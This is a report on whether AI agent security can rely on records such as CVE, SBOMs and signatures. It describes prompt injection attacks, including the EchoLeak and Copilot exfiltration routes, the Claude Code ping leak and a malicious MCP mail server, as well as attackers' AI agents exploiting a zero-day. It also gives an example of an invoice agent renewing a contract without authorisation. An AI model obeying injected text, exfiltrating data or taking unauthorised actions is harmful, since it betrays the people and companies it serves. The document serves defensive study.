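# Whether AI agent security can rely on knowing the attacker's tools

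## How AI agents are attacked and what defenders can know in advance

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. Companies now use agents to answer mail, process invoices and edit code. Agents run on ordinary software and can go wrong in all the same ways. Defenders have long tracked these problems with catalogues of known flaws, lists of the components in a product, and patterns that identify previously seen attacks. But agents also act on text and load add-ons from strangers, and it is much less clear how much records of past problems can help with the risks this creates.

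### A company assistant

A small company's AI assistant might read the sales mailbox, send mail through an installed tool and hold a credential (a secret token that gives access) for the company's code repository. An employee asks it to tell a customer when a certain bug will be fixed. The language model only produces text, so a surrounding program, called the harness, runs the tools. The harness gives the model the employee's request and a list of tools, and the model writes a structured request to search the mailbox for that customer. The harness runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes a request for the bug's entry in the repository, which the harness fetches with the credential. Finally, the model writes a request for the mail tool to send a reply, giving the recipient, subject and body. Each of these three requests is a tool call. Other software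 can inspect a tool call and refuse it before the harness runs it.

An agent's credentials can allow actions that nobody authorised it to take. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, gives the example of an agent that handles invoices and notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. An employee would recognise the renewal as a new commitment and ask someone, while conventional software would stop because renewals fall outside its rules. The agent may infer that renewing would help it process invoices, and try to pay. The vendor and the amount may both fall within its limits, even though nobody authorised it to sign a contract. Similarly, the assistant's repository credential might allow it to delete code, which its job never requires.

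Prompt injection is text that an attacker places where an agent will read it, to make the agent act for the attacker. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve it for interview, and the model may comply. A database can keep commands and data strictly apart, but a language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, including both the recruiter's and the candidate's, so he thinks nobody may ever fully fix the problem. Any email sent to the company assistant could contain such text.

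The mail tool is an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to tools and data. Under the MCP specification, tools count as arbitrary code execution, and a tool's description of its own behaviour counts as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. The protocol cannot enforce this, so whoever builds the agent is responsible for doing so.

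The company might also install a skill, a package of instructions, often with code, that an agent loads for a particular type of task, such as preparing a price quotation. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced a format in which the model first sees only each skill's name and description, then reads the rest when a task needs it. Anthropic warned in the same post that a malicious skill could direct the model to send data out.

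MCP servers and skills pose different problems for defenders. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*, an article on a white paper by the security firm Noma, reports that a call to an MCP server leaves a record of what was sent and returned, while a skill's text takes effect inside the model's reasoning, where nobody can tie a later action to a particular line. Updates are easier to handle with skills, because a skill is usually a static file that changes only when someone replaces it, whereas an MCP server set to "latest" fetches new code every time the agent loads.

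### Three test cases

In the malicious update, a new version of the mail tool secretly copies outgoing mail to an outsider. The assistant does not detect the copying, because it still calls the tool to send one message to one customer, and the tool adds the second recipient afterwards.

Postmark, an email delivery service, reported that an impostor had published an MCP server under its name on npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. The impostor built up trust over 15 versions, then added code in version 1.0.16 that sent a blind copy of every email to an external server. Koi, the security firm that found the package, traced the theft to a single added line. It noted that the developer had not exploited a zero-day (a vulnerability exploited before a patch is publicly available). Users had already given the tool permission to send mail. Koi says the tool worked well for months before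 the malicious version, which is hard to reconcile with the dates in ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025). ThaiCERT dates the upload to 15 September 2025 and the malicious version to 17 September. If those dates are right, the package was clean for only two days.

An attacker can email an AI assistant a single sentence telling it to send a contract to a stranger. The attacker doesn't need access to the company's machines or a bug in its software, because the assistant already has permission to read files and send mail, and the attack uses the mail tool as designed.

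*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, analyzes eleven attacks, including one that Microsoft 365 Copilot was vulnerable to. The attacker sent a message containing a hidden instruction. When the user asked Copilot about the message, for instance for a summary, the instruction made Copilot look for sensitive information, encode it in characters that do not show on the screen (a technique called ASCII smuggling), and put it into a harmless-looking link. Clicking the link sent the data to the attacker.

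Having seen one such message helps less than a defender might hope. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. The strongest attack in the standard test set succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest new attack, which CAISI staff and British colleagues wrote for that model, succeeded 81% of the time. Across five harmful tasks, average success also rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% when they tried each attack 25 times. The model is two years old, so the percentages are no guide to current agents, but the gap between familiar and new wording is relevant to how much records of past attacks can help. David C's point that an attacker has endless ways to rephrase an instruction is a reason to expect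 some gap to remain. He therefore advises wariness about any filter that blocks known bad phrases.

In the unknown-flaw case, an attachment exploits an unrecorded bug in legitimate software to run code on the agent's machine. Suppose the program that turns documents into text for the assistant has a bug its maker doesn't know about. Opening the file is enough to run the attacker's code, which can then read the repository credential and use it directly, without fooling the language model. The theft may involve no tool call, in which case a check on tool calls would miss it.

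### Four things a defender may know

Before an attack, a defender can know which flaws have been publicly disclosed. A vulnerability is a flaw in a product that an attacker can exploit, and CVE is the public catalogue that gives each disclosed vulnerability an identifier. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), authorised organisations called CNAs assign the identifiers, ideally at the time of disclosure. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds severity scores and product lists to these records, but since April 2026 the standards agency that runs it has done so only for the vulnerabilities it ranks as most important (NIST, 2026). The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists vulnerabilities that attackers have already used. *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA,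 requires each entry to have a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy.

A defender can also know which components are present. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, which NCSC New Zealand's *Joint Guidance* (2026) calls an "ingredients list". For the company assistant, it would include the mail tool, the document converter and the version of each. The company could learn from this list that it runs version 1.0.16 of the mail tool, but not that this version steals mail.

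Defenders recognise known attacks by their signatures, which are recorded patterns such as file hashes or strings. Koi ended its report on the mail tool with a short list of signatures: the package name, the malicious versions, and the address and domain that received the stolen mail. Anyone could search their logs for that domain once Koi had published it, but defenders had no reason to do so on the day the malicious version came out.

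Finally, a defender can know what the agent is allowed to do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* defines a policy as a set of constraints on actions and on where information may flow. An authorised user, administrator or developer sets the policy, and nothing the agent reads from outside can expand what it permits. The assistant's policy might let it send mail only to addresses in the customer database, and let it read bug reports but never change code. A reference monitor checks every action and blocks any that the policy does not permit.

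Writing such a policy requires knowing the assistant's job, but not any particular attack. A company can also draw up an SBOM without knowing of any attack, but the SBOM stops nothing until someone matches one of its entries to a record of a known problem. The rule about customer addresses would stop the contract from going to the stranger however the email was worded, even the first time anyone tried the attack.

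### The argument against relying on records alone

The case has five premises:

1. Controls built on records stop only what someone has recorded.
2. Some attacks on agents arrive with no record.
3. Those attacks are common enough, or costly enough, to matter.
4. Other controls stop them without a record.
5. Those controls cost less than the harm they prevent.

If all five premises hold, agent security cannot rest only on records such as CVE, SBOMs and signatures, though these should stay in place. This conclusion also depends on the premises about other controls. Without them, a company would know about a gap but have no sensible way to fill it. It might have to accept the risk or, as David C suggests for systems that cannot tolerate it, not use a language model for the job.

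It is close to true by definition that records stop only what has been recorded, but one record can help stop more than one attack. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for human approval before running many shell commands that could contact unknown domains, but it ran the network command ping without asking. An instruction hidden in a code file could therefore make it read secret keys and leak them through the address lookup that ping performs. Closing this hole, recorded as CVE-2025-55284, defeats every message that depends on the same route, including messages nobody has written yet. Defenders can also detect attacks they have no record of through anomaly detection, which flags behaviour that departs from a norm and which the premise does not cover. Koi says its software flagged the mail tool because the tool's behaviour had changed between versions. Koi sells that software,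 so its account of how promptly the software worked deserves some caution.

The mail tool shows that attacks can arrive unrecorded. *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025), an entry in the security company Snyk's database, dates from 26 September, nine days after the release that ThaiCERT reports. Even then, Snyk marked the CVE identifier as not available. The CVE Program's rules allow but do not require an identifier for a product that someone has altered to make it malicious. Without an identifier, the package could not enter the KEV catalogue either. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security policy, CISA states in its August 2026 guidance that the CVE programme is not a comprehensive list of vulnerabilities and expects federal agencies to deal with the gaps anyway.

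There is less evidence that such attacks are common or do much damage. Koi estimated that the mail tool stole 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, which would total 27,000 to 135,000 over nine days. It started from 1,500 weekly downloads and assumed that a fifth were in active use, that each of those was a separate organisation, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi concedes that every step after the download count is a guess. The eleven attacks in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* show what is possible but not how often it happens, since almost all of them come from the published work of one security researcher, Johann Rehberger.

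Other controls work without a record only under conditions that may not hold, even in the test cases. According to the paper, a correct policy blocks a prohibited action whatever its cause, provided the monitor works and every action passes through it. In the malicious update, a monitor that checks only the assistant's tool calls finds one permitted recipient. To catch the copy, it would have to check mail as it leaves the tool. The policy may also be wrong, as when a list of permitted commands mistakenly allowed ping, a flaw in the control itself that no one had recorded. Some rules are also hard to state exactly. The paper treats it as an open problem how to turn an instruction such as "do not share sensitive data" into something a machine can check, because what counts as sensitive depends on the situation.

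The objection is likely to matter most to defenders when security controls obstruct legitimate work. OpenAI warns that such controls can push users towards less governed alternatives. A rule that lets an assistant write only to existing customers keeps it from sending the contract to a stranger, but also prevents it from answering a new customer's first enquiry.

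## Zero-day attacks

If defenders don't know about the bug in the assistant's document converter, no catalogue lists it and no patch exists. Whether a company should pay for controls that don't rely on a record of the flaw depends partly on how often attackers use unknown flaws and how long they can do so before defenders respond.

### What counts as a zero-day

*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski et al., 2026) defines a zero-day as a vulnerability that someone maliciously exploited against real targets before a patch was publicly available. Charrier, Sadowski and their colleagues work for the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which publishes a yearly count of zero-days. Their definition depends only on the dates of the first attack and the patch, not on who knew about the flaw.

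An undiscovered bug in the converter is therefore not a zero-day, and it is harmless until somebody finds it. A bug that the maker knows about but is still working to patch becomes a zero-day as soon as an attacker uses it. After the patch comes out, a company that has not installed it is exposed to a publicly known flaw. An attack then may do just as much damage, but the company could have prevented it by updating.

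Attackers can exploit the same flaw against some victims before a patch is released and against others afterward. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, an article on the annual report of Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, gives the example of a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server. At least two groups exploited it as a zero-day, and three more exploited it after Microsoft released patches.

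Counts of zero-days are only a rough guide to how many attacks have no record. A zero-day can have a record, because the software's maker may warn users before the patch is ready, and some attacks with no record, such as the malicious mail tool, are not zero-days.

### From discovery to patch

Suppose an attacker finds a bug in the converter in March and starts using it in April. In June, investigators at one victim work out what happened and tell the converter's maker, which publishes a warning. A CNA assigns the bug a CVE identifier. The assistant's owner uses a vulnerability scanner, which compares installed software with lists of known flaws, and the scanner's vendor adds a check for the bug. The maker releases a patch, and the owner installs it in July.

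Record-based controls start to work at different points on this timeline, and none works in April or May. A signature could come first, because it takes only one victim who notices the attack and shares what it looked like. The scanner can flag the converter only after the scanner's vendor has added a check for the flaw, and CISA can list the flaw in the KEV catalogue only after a CNA has assigned the identifier. None of these controls removes the bug, which stays until the owner installs the patch in July.

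The order changes if a friendly researcher finds the bug first. The maker can then publish the warning and the patch together, so users have a chance to update before the first attack, if one ever comes.

### The MONAI Label case

MONAI Label is an open-source server that research teams use to label medical scans and train imaging models. In September 2026, attackers used their own AI agents to find and exploit an unrecorded flaw in it. The target was ordinary server software of the kind that might run beside a company's own agent.

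Most of what is known comes from a report Amazon published on 20 November, quoted at length in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026). On 10 September, Amazon's investigators found a server running Cairn, an open-source framework in which AI agents carry out penetration tests (authorised break-ins that look for weaknesses). Its operator had left the server open to the internet, so Amazon could read the prompts and the history of the agents' work. The operator had given the agents the addresses of university servers in East Asia and a goal, "obtain shell access" (gain the ability to run commands on a machine). The agents chose their own steps. Amazon linked the operator to China with moderate confidence.

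Constantin (2026) reports in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* that the campaign began on 8 September and ran for about 48 hours. The agents took 11 minutes to go from first mapping MONAI Label's interface to being able to write files on the server. The Hacker News (2026) reports in *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* that they gained full control of the machine in a later session.

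Most of the campaign failed. KBY Technologies' *Amazon* (2026) describes an attempt on a university database that accepted connections without a password. The agents spent roughly 16 hours and 148 actions on it and on services around it, trying known techniques and Log4Shell, a notorious flaw made public in 2021, without success. On another university's server, they spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 username and password combinations, and none worked. It is hard to tell from outside why each attempt failed, but the agents did much worse with familiar methods than with a flaw that nobody had recorded.

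Amazon said with high confidence that the flaw was a zero-day, because it could find no fix, advisory or earlier mention of it. Others may still have known about it, but the dates alone satisfy Google's definition. Amazon did not name the product. Reed (2026), a security engineer, inferred in the newsletter *SecBlog Weekly 013* that it was MONAI Label, based on a security advisory that credits Amazon's disclosure account. The CVE record, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-133968* (2026), also gives September 2026 as the start of exploitation.

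The table counts days from the start of the campaign. The date of the source fix comes from The Hacker News, the dates of the advisory and the installable version from Reed, and the date of the CVE record from Intruder.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 8 September | What a MONAI Label user could do with public records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 September | Agents find and exploit the flaw | 0–2 | Nothing |
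| 19 October | Maintainers add a fix to the public source code | 41 | Nothing, unless they followed changes to the code |
| 18 November | Maintainers publish an advisory | 71 | Learn of the flaw and restrict access |
| 20 November | CVE record appears | 73 | Match the server to an identifier |
| 22 November | Version 0.8.6 comes out | 75 | Install the fix |
| 23 November | CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalogue | 76 | Treat the update as urgent |

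For the first 71 days, then, a scanner had no advisory to match against. Amazon did know, because it had been reading the attackers' history since 10 September, and it later contacted the maintainers. But that knowledge protected other users only once it became public.

The 30 days between the source fix and the advisory may have been riskier still. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. A fix in public source code is one such clue. An attacker who watched the code could have learned of the flaw in October, while users who relied on advisories had to wait until mid-November. No report shows that anyone did this with MONAI Label.

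Users had no fixed version to install until four days after the advisory. Greig's article, published during that time, says the maintainers had fixed the bug, but they had fixed it only in the source code, not in the version people could download. The Hacker News advised users to block untrusted networks from reaching the server and to turn on its login, which is off by default. Either step would also have hindered an outsider without an account in September, and neither requires knowing about the flaw.

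CISA's records also conflicted. According to Reed, the CISA assessment attached to the CVE record gave exploitation as "none", yet CISA listed the flaw as exploited on 23 November. US federal civilian agencies had until 26 November to deal with it, eleven weeks into the attackers' campaign. Networks Asia's *Weekly Security Brief* (2026) notes that this deadline does not bind anyone else.

One case is limited evidence. KBY Technologies found no independent analysis of the attackers' server, so the account of what the agents did relies on Amazon, although the maintainers confirmed the flaw. Greig writes that the attackers used the flaw to breach a second university, while The Hacker News says that Amazon believes this but has not confirmed it.

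### How many zero-days, and how much warning

Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. The total had stayed between 60 and 100 for several years, with no sign of a surge by the end of 2025. Operating systems accounted for 39 of the 90 and browsers for fewer than a tenth. Another 43 affected business software and equipment, about half of it security and networking products. An agent needs an operating system and often a browser, so it shares some of this risk, but the figures do not show how often attackers used a zero-day to reach an agent.

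The count includes only zero-days that somebody detected and disclosed, so the true number is unknown. Charrier and colleagues think the count probably understates attacks on devices at the edge of a network, such as routers, because most of them cannot run the monitoring software that would reveal an intrusion. The MONAI Label attack was discovered because its operator forgot to put a password on a server. A more careful operator might have kept the flaw secret for much longer.

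Time to exploit is a common measure of how much warning defenders get. *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's annual summary of its investigations, estimates that the mean for 2025 was minus seven days, meaning that exploitation began on average a week before the patch (Kutscher, 2026). GTIG's average for 2018 was 63 days, as Help Net Security reports, so by this measure defenders had about two months to install a patch before attacks began.

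A mean alone cannot establish Kutscher's conclusion that attackers now routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists. Suppose attackers first used nine flaws one day after their patches, and a tenth 75 days before its patch, as with MONAI Label. The mean would be minus 6.6 days, close to Mandiant's figure, even though installing each patch on the day it came out would have protected the defender in nine cases out of ten. To know how often patching comes too late, a defender would need the share of flaws exploited before a patch existed, or at least the median time from patch to exploitation.

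The time to exploit also depends on the end point. For MONAI Label, counting from 8 September, it is minus 41 days if the source fix counts as the patch, minus 75 days if only an installable version does, and minus 73 days if the end point is the CVE record instead.

Several other figures sound similar but measure something else. The 11 minutes in Amazon's report are the time the agents took to find a flaw and begin using it, with no reference to a patch. The 22 seconds in the headline about Mandiant's report are the median time between one criminal group first gaining access to a network and handing that access to another group, down from more than eight hours in 2022. Mandiant's median "dwell time" of 14 days is how long intruders were inside a network before anyone noticed them. Dwell time matters for controls that detect attacks after they have begun, but it does not show how old the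 flaw was.

### Cheaper discovery

The number of zero-days depends partly on how much work it takes to find a new flaw and turn it into an attack, and AI is reducing that work. In May 2026 Google said it had found a zero-day exploit (a program that takes advantage of such a flaw) that criminals had developed with AI. CyberScoop's *Google spotted an AI-developed zero-day before attackers could use it* reports that the exploit could get past two-factor authentication in a popular web-based administration tool. A well-known criminal group planned to use it on a large scale, but Google warned the tool's maker, which patched the flaw before the campaign began.

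The evidence that AI played a role was the code's unusually thorough comments and invented severity score. Google had not established whether AI also found the flaw or only helped to exploit it. CyberScoop mentions no victims, so "zero-day" here seems to mean that an exploit existed before the patch, which is looser than GTIG's own definition. The outcome was better than with MONAI Label because a defender found out before the mass attack and the maker had time to act.

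Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published at the end of September, found that AI was measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit vulnerabilities and which kinds they discover. The 2025 count of 90 predates most of this change, so it may be a poor guide to 2026.

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives some idea of the cost. It describes a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls. The institute had not deliberately planted a route in, as it had in the easier network that an AI model first compromised in April. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, compromised Zero Energy without human help in every completed run, and both did original security research to do so. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.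 GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. Its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards against misuse, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. The results therefore do not show what a member of the public could do with the released version, or whether an alert defender would have stopped the attack. They suggest, however, that looking for an unrecorded way into a network no longer has to be expensive. If an attempt costs a few hundred dollars, attackers may find it worthwhile to target small companies that would not have justified a week of a human expert's time.

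### Whether zero-days matter enough

The third premise of the argument against relying on records alone was that unrecorded attacks are common or damaging enough to matter. There are serious reasons to think zero-day attacks are not common.

Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities, according to figures from the security firm VulnCheck reported in Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). That share has held steady even though the number of recorded flaws more than doubled to over 100,000 by mid-November. A company that patches the small share known to be under attack will avoid much of the danger.

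But the 1.4% is a share of flaws, and premise 3 is about attacks. Attackers can use one flaw in thousands of intrusions, and the share leaves out flaws that they know about but nobody has recorded. If the share was about the same in 2025, when around 50,000 flaws were added to the catalogue, attackers exploited roughly 700 of that year's flaws, and the 90 zero-days that Google counted would be about one in eight of those. VulnCheck and Google count differently, so the true proportion could be quite different, but this rough estimate suggests that zero-days are a sizeable minority of the flaws that attackers use.

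Data on how intruders get in support a similar conclusion. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) attributes 32% of the intrusions it investigated in 2025 to exploits, more than to any other route. According to ComplexDiscovery, that percentage covers only cases where Mandiant could identify the way in, and IBM put exploitation at 40% of incidents in its own data. Both figures include old flaws as well as new ones. Voice phishing, in which a caller talks an employee into giving access, accounted for 11% in Mandiant's data, and SecurityWeek gives 9% for stolen credentials. Overall, Mandiant believes that the vast majority of successful intrusions still come from basic human and systemic failures, and that breaches in 2025 were not the direct result of AI.

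Most intruders did not need a zero-day. A company that runs an agent with a weak password or an unpatched server would gain more from fixing that problem than from preparing for an unknown flaw in the document converter. In the MONAI Label campaign, 30,000 password guesses failed, which supports this conclusion.

The damage zero-days do is a stronger reason to take them seriously. SecurityWeek names the three flaws that attackers exploited most often in Mandiant's cases. At least two began as zero-days, the SharePoint flaw and one in Oracle's E-Business Suite, which large companies use for tasks such as accounting. According to Charrier and colleagues, attackers were exploiting the Oracle software by 9 August 2025, weeks before a patch, and suspicious activity went back to 10 July. In late September, executives at numerous organisations received emails threatening to release stolen data.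 Prompt patching could not have protected the companies whose data was stolen in August.

An agent can make a single successful exploit more damaging, because the machine it runs on may hold credentials for mail, code and payments. How much an attacker gains depends on how well the owner has contained the agent. There is still little direct evidence of zero-day attacks on agents, but expecting them is a reasonable inference from attacks on other software.

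Fast disclosure can shrink the problem considerably, as the PHP flaws of October 2026 showed. PHP is a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. Security researchers found two critical flaws in it with the help of OpenAI and Google models and reported them to PHP's developers, who shipped emergency fixes on 21 October (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches...*, 2026). News of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would outpace the fixes. By 26 October attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK reported no mass exploitation (*PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026).

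PHP's users had an installable fix almost as soon as they had the warning, whereas MONAI Label's users waited 34 days from the source fix to a version they could install. The main difference was that researchers found the PHP flaws before any known attacker did. AI helped the defenders in that case, just as it helped the attackers in September. Some organizations did not rely on the patch alone. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, which kept some attackers out but also turned away ordinary visitors.

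## What the CVE catalogue leaves out

Scanners cannot warn users about a flaw until someone records it. Many scanners rely on CVE for these records, but its rules exclude some of the problems that affect agents. Other problems get a record late or without the details a scanner needs, and some records describe flaws that do not exist.

### How a flaw gets a CVE record

Suppose a researcher finds the bug in the assistant's document converter before any attacker does. She reports it to a CNA, ideally the one whose scope (the products or findings it covers) best fits the converter. That CNA is often the converter's maker, since many software companies are CNAs for their own products. If the maker is not a CNA, she can report the bug to a CNA of last resort, which takes cases that no other CNA covers, such as MITRE, the US non-profit organisation that also runs the programme's secretariat.

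The CNA then decides whether the bug counts as a vulnerability. Under the CVE Program's rules, it should assign an identifier if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, the product is within its scope, and the flaw is already public or soon will be. If it can't decide after an honest effort, it should assign one anyway, so that people have a common name for the problem.

The main deadlines start only when a flaw becomes public. The best-placed CNA then has 72 hours to respond. If it refuses or does not answer, a supervising organisation called a Root decides whether there is a vulnerability. If there is, the Root has 72 hours from learning of the refusal to have another CNA assign the identifier. A CNA that discloses a flaw under its own identifier must publish the full record within 72 hours. The MONAI Label record met this limit because it appeared two days after the advisory, and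 the 71 days before the advisory did not count towards the limit.

A CVE record must name at least one affected product, describe the flaw and link to a public source. That source has to exist by the time the record appears, so the catalogue can list a flaw no earlier than its first public disclosure. The NVD then copies the record and may add its own details.

### Problems the rules exclude

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness that an attacker can use to harm a product's "confidentiality, integrity, or availability", that is, to read secrets, alter data or stop a system from working. The table applies the rules in force since 25 August 2026 to problems that a company assistant might have.

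| Problem | Rule | Can it get an identifier? |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose malicious code | 4.1.7 | No |
| A product that someone has altered to make it malicious | 4.1.8 | At the CNA's discretion |
| An attack that gets past an inherently imperfect detector | 4.1.6 | Normally no |
| An insecure default setting | 4.1.3 | Normally yes |
| A well-documented unsafe setting that the owner chose | 4.1.3.5 | Normally no |
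| A flaw in software that was never publicly available | 4.2.10 | Normally no |
| A flaw that nobody has disclosed or expects to disclose | 4.2.5 | No |
| A flaw in a cloud service or AI product | 4.2.3 | Yes, if it meets the other conditions |

The malicious update falls between the first two rows. The mail tool worked properly until version 1.0.16, so a CNA could treat it as a product that someone altered and give it an identifier. But the same impostor published every version, so a CNA might instead decide that the package was a trap from the start. The rules don't settle the matter because they don't define "general purpose".

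Leaving malicious software out of the catalogue is reasonable. A vulnerability record helps people repair a product they want to keep, usually by naming a fixed version, but a package written to steal mail has no fixed version and can only be removed. Attackers can also publish such packages by the thousand, and listing them would make the records of flaws in legitimate products hard to find. However, if the company's scanner relies on CVE, it can report no problems while the mail tool copies every message to an outsider.

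The malicious message cannot itself have a vulnerability, because an email is not a product. The weakness would have to be in the assistant that obeys it or in whatever was supposed to stop it. Suppose the company buys a filter that screens incoming mail for hidden instructions, and an attacker rewords a message until it gets through. This does not normally count as a vulnerability in the filter, unless the filter is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific bug. The rule makes sense, because otherwise every imperfect filter would keep accumulating entries, but a filter with no CVE records may still miss many attacks.

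The unknown flaw in the document converter fits the definition. It has no record only because nobody has reported it, and the catalogue can cover it once somebody does.

Much of what could go wrong with the assistant is specific to the company. If the company's staff wrote the harness and never released it, CNAs should not assign identifiers to bugs in it. The repository credential would not count as a vulnerability either if an employee knowingly gave the assistant permission to delete code. No outsider could write a useful public record of either problem, since no other company has the same harness or credential. The company has to find both by looking at its own system.

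Flaws in cloud services are eligible for CVE identifiers, but providers have considerable discretion. A CNA should disclose a flaw and assign an identifier if the flaw could do significant harm, or if anyone besides the CNA or the supplier needs to act. A provider that fixes a minor bug on its own servers can reasonably decide that neither condition applies. Its customers would then have no record of the bug.

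### Whether prompt injection is a vulnerability

At least one prompt injection attack has a CVE identifier. In June 2025 Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711 for EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security firm Aim Security discovered and named. The attacker sent the victim an email with hidden instructions. When the victim later asked Copilot an ordinary question about work, Copilot could retrieve that email as background, along with confidential documents. The instructions made Copilot put confidential data into the web address of an image, and the victim's browser sent the data out when it tried to load the image. Unlike the invisible-character attack on Copilot described earlier, EchoLeak did not need the victim to click anything.

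By the time customers saw the CVE identifier, Microsoft had already fixed the problem on its own servers, so they had nothing to install. The identifier also covers only Microsoft's product. If a customer's own assistant loads images from any address, an attacker might be able to steal data in the same way, and the customer's scanner would not connect that flaw with a record about Copilot.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* supports treating such attacks as flaws in the application. It proposes two tests for giving a model its own identifier: whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaches security, and whether the problem is particular to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is almost always no, because a model that follows a hidden instruction is still predicting text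 as designed, and other models are open to the same kind of attack. The one exception NVIDIA considers is a model that an attacker has corrupted through its training data, because users could identify that model's file and replace it.

NVIDIA compares this to SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query. The database works as designed, and the fault lies with the application that passed on the query unchecked. But David C warned against the comparison, because developers can completely remove an SQL injection flaw and may never manage that with prompt injection. An application's maker can limit how data leaves, for example by blocking images from unknown addresses, but the model may still follow the next hidden instruction. NVIDIA is probably right about who should receive the identifier, but each identifier will tend to cover only one way for data to leave one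 product.

Under the CVE rules on shared components, when a product is vulnerable because of another product it relies on, CNAs must give each affected product its own identifier if the component can be used securely, and one identifier for all of them if it can't. Someone who believes that language models can never be used safely on untrusted text could therefore argue for a single record covering almost every agent. That record would be of little use because it could not list a version to update to. Separate identifiers make more sense if an application can be made safe by limiting what the model can do, and Microsoft's handling of EchoLeak is consistent with that view.

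The programme has been trying to write clearer guidance. According to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025), its AI working group presented a draft playbook in October 2025 on when flaws in AI products should get identifiers. Prompt injection was one of the playbook's main subjects. Like NVIDIA, the group thought that most problems arise in applications rather than in models. Members also discussed the need to distinguish vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits. For EchoLeak, the exploit would be the email, and the weakness would be a general type of mistake, such as letting untrusted text control where data goes. The vulnerability would be the instance of that mistake in Copilot.

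### What the catalogue holds on agents

*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) assembled a dataset of flaws in MCP software. A search of the CVE database for records from January 2025 to February 2026 that mentioned "MCP" or the protocol's full name returned 119 results. Removing duplicates and inactive entries left 108. Of these, 72 had nothing to do with the protocol, because "MCP" is also an abbreviation in fields such as chip packaging and industrial control. Removing eight more that mentioned the protocol only in passing and four that were incomplete or unconfirmed left 24.

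Most of the 24 are familiar programming mistakes. In 18, the software failed to check its input properly. CNAs or the NVD rated 21 of the 24 high or critical. One was in Anthropic's MCP server for Git, a system for tracking changes to code. The server passed some of its input straight to a command line, so an attacker who could influence that input, for instance through prompt injection, could run commands on the machine. Anthropic fixed this in December 2025. As with the ping flaw in Claude Code, this one had a single record and needed a single fix, though any number of malicious messages could have exploited it.

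He and colleagues took every candidate from the CVE database, so their dataset cannot show what share of MCP flaws lack identifiers. To measure that share, they would have needed to start from a source outside the database, such as projects' own security notices or code histories, and then check which flaws had a CVE record. The dataset also has no category for servers built to steal data. It is incomplete even for MCP flaws that do have identifiers, since it omits two critical ones that the paper itself cites, CVE-2025-49596 in MCP Inspector and CVE-2025-6514 in mcp-remote.

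Agent software now accounts for far more than 24 records. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, counted CVE records by vendor for the first half of 2026. OpenClaw, an open-source personal AI agent, had 495, more than Oracle or Adobe. He saw this as a good sign because it meant somebody was taking responsibility for reporting the flaws.

If he is right, a company choosing software for its assistant should be careful about comparing CVE counts. A product may have hundreds of records because it has many flaws or unusually diligent maintainers, and probably some of both, while one with no records may be very safe or may never have been examined.

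### Late and incomplete records

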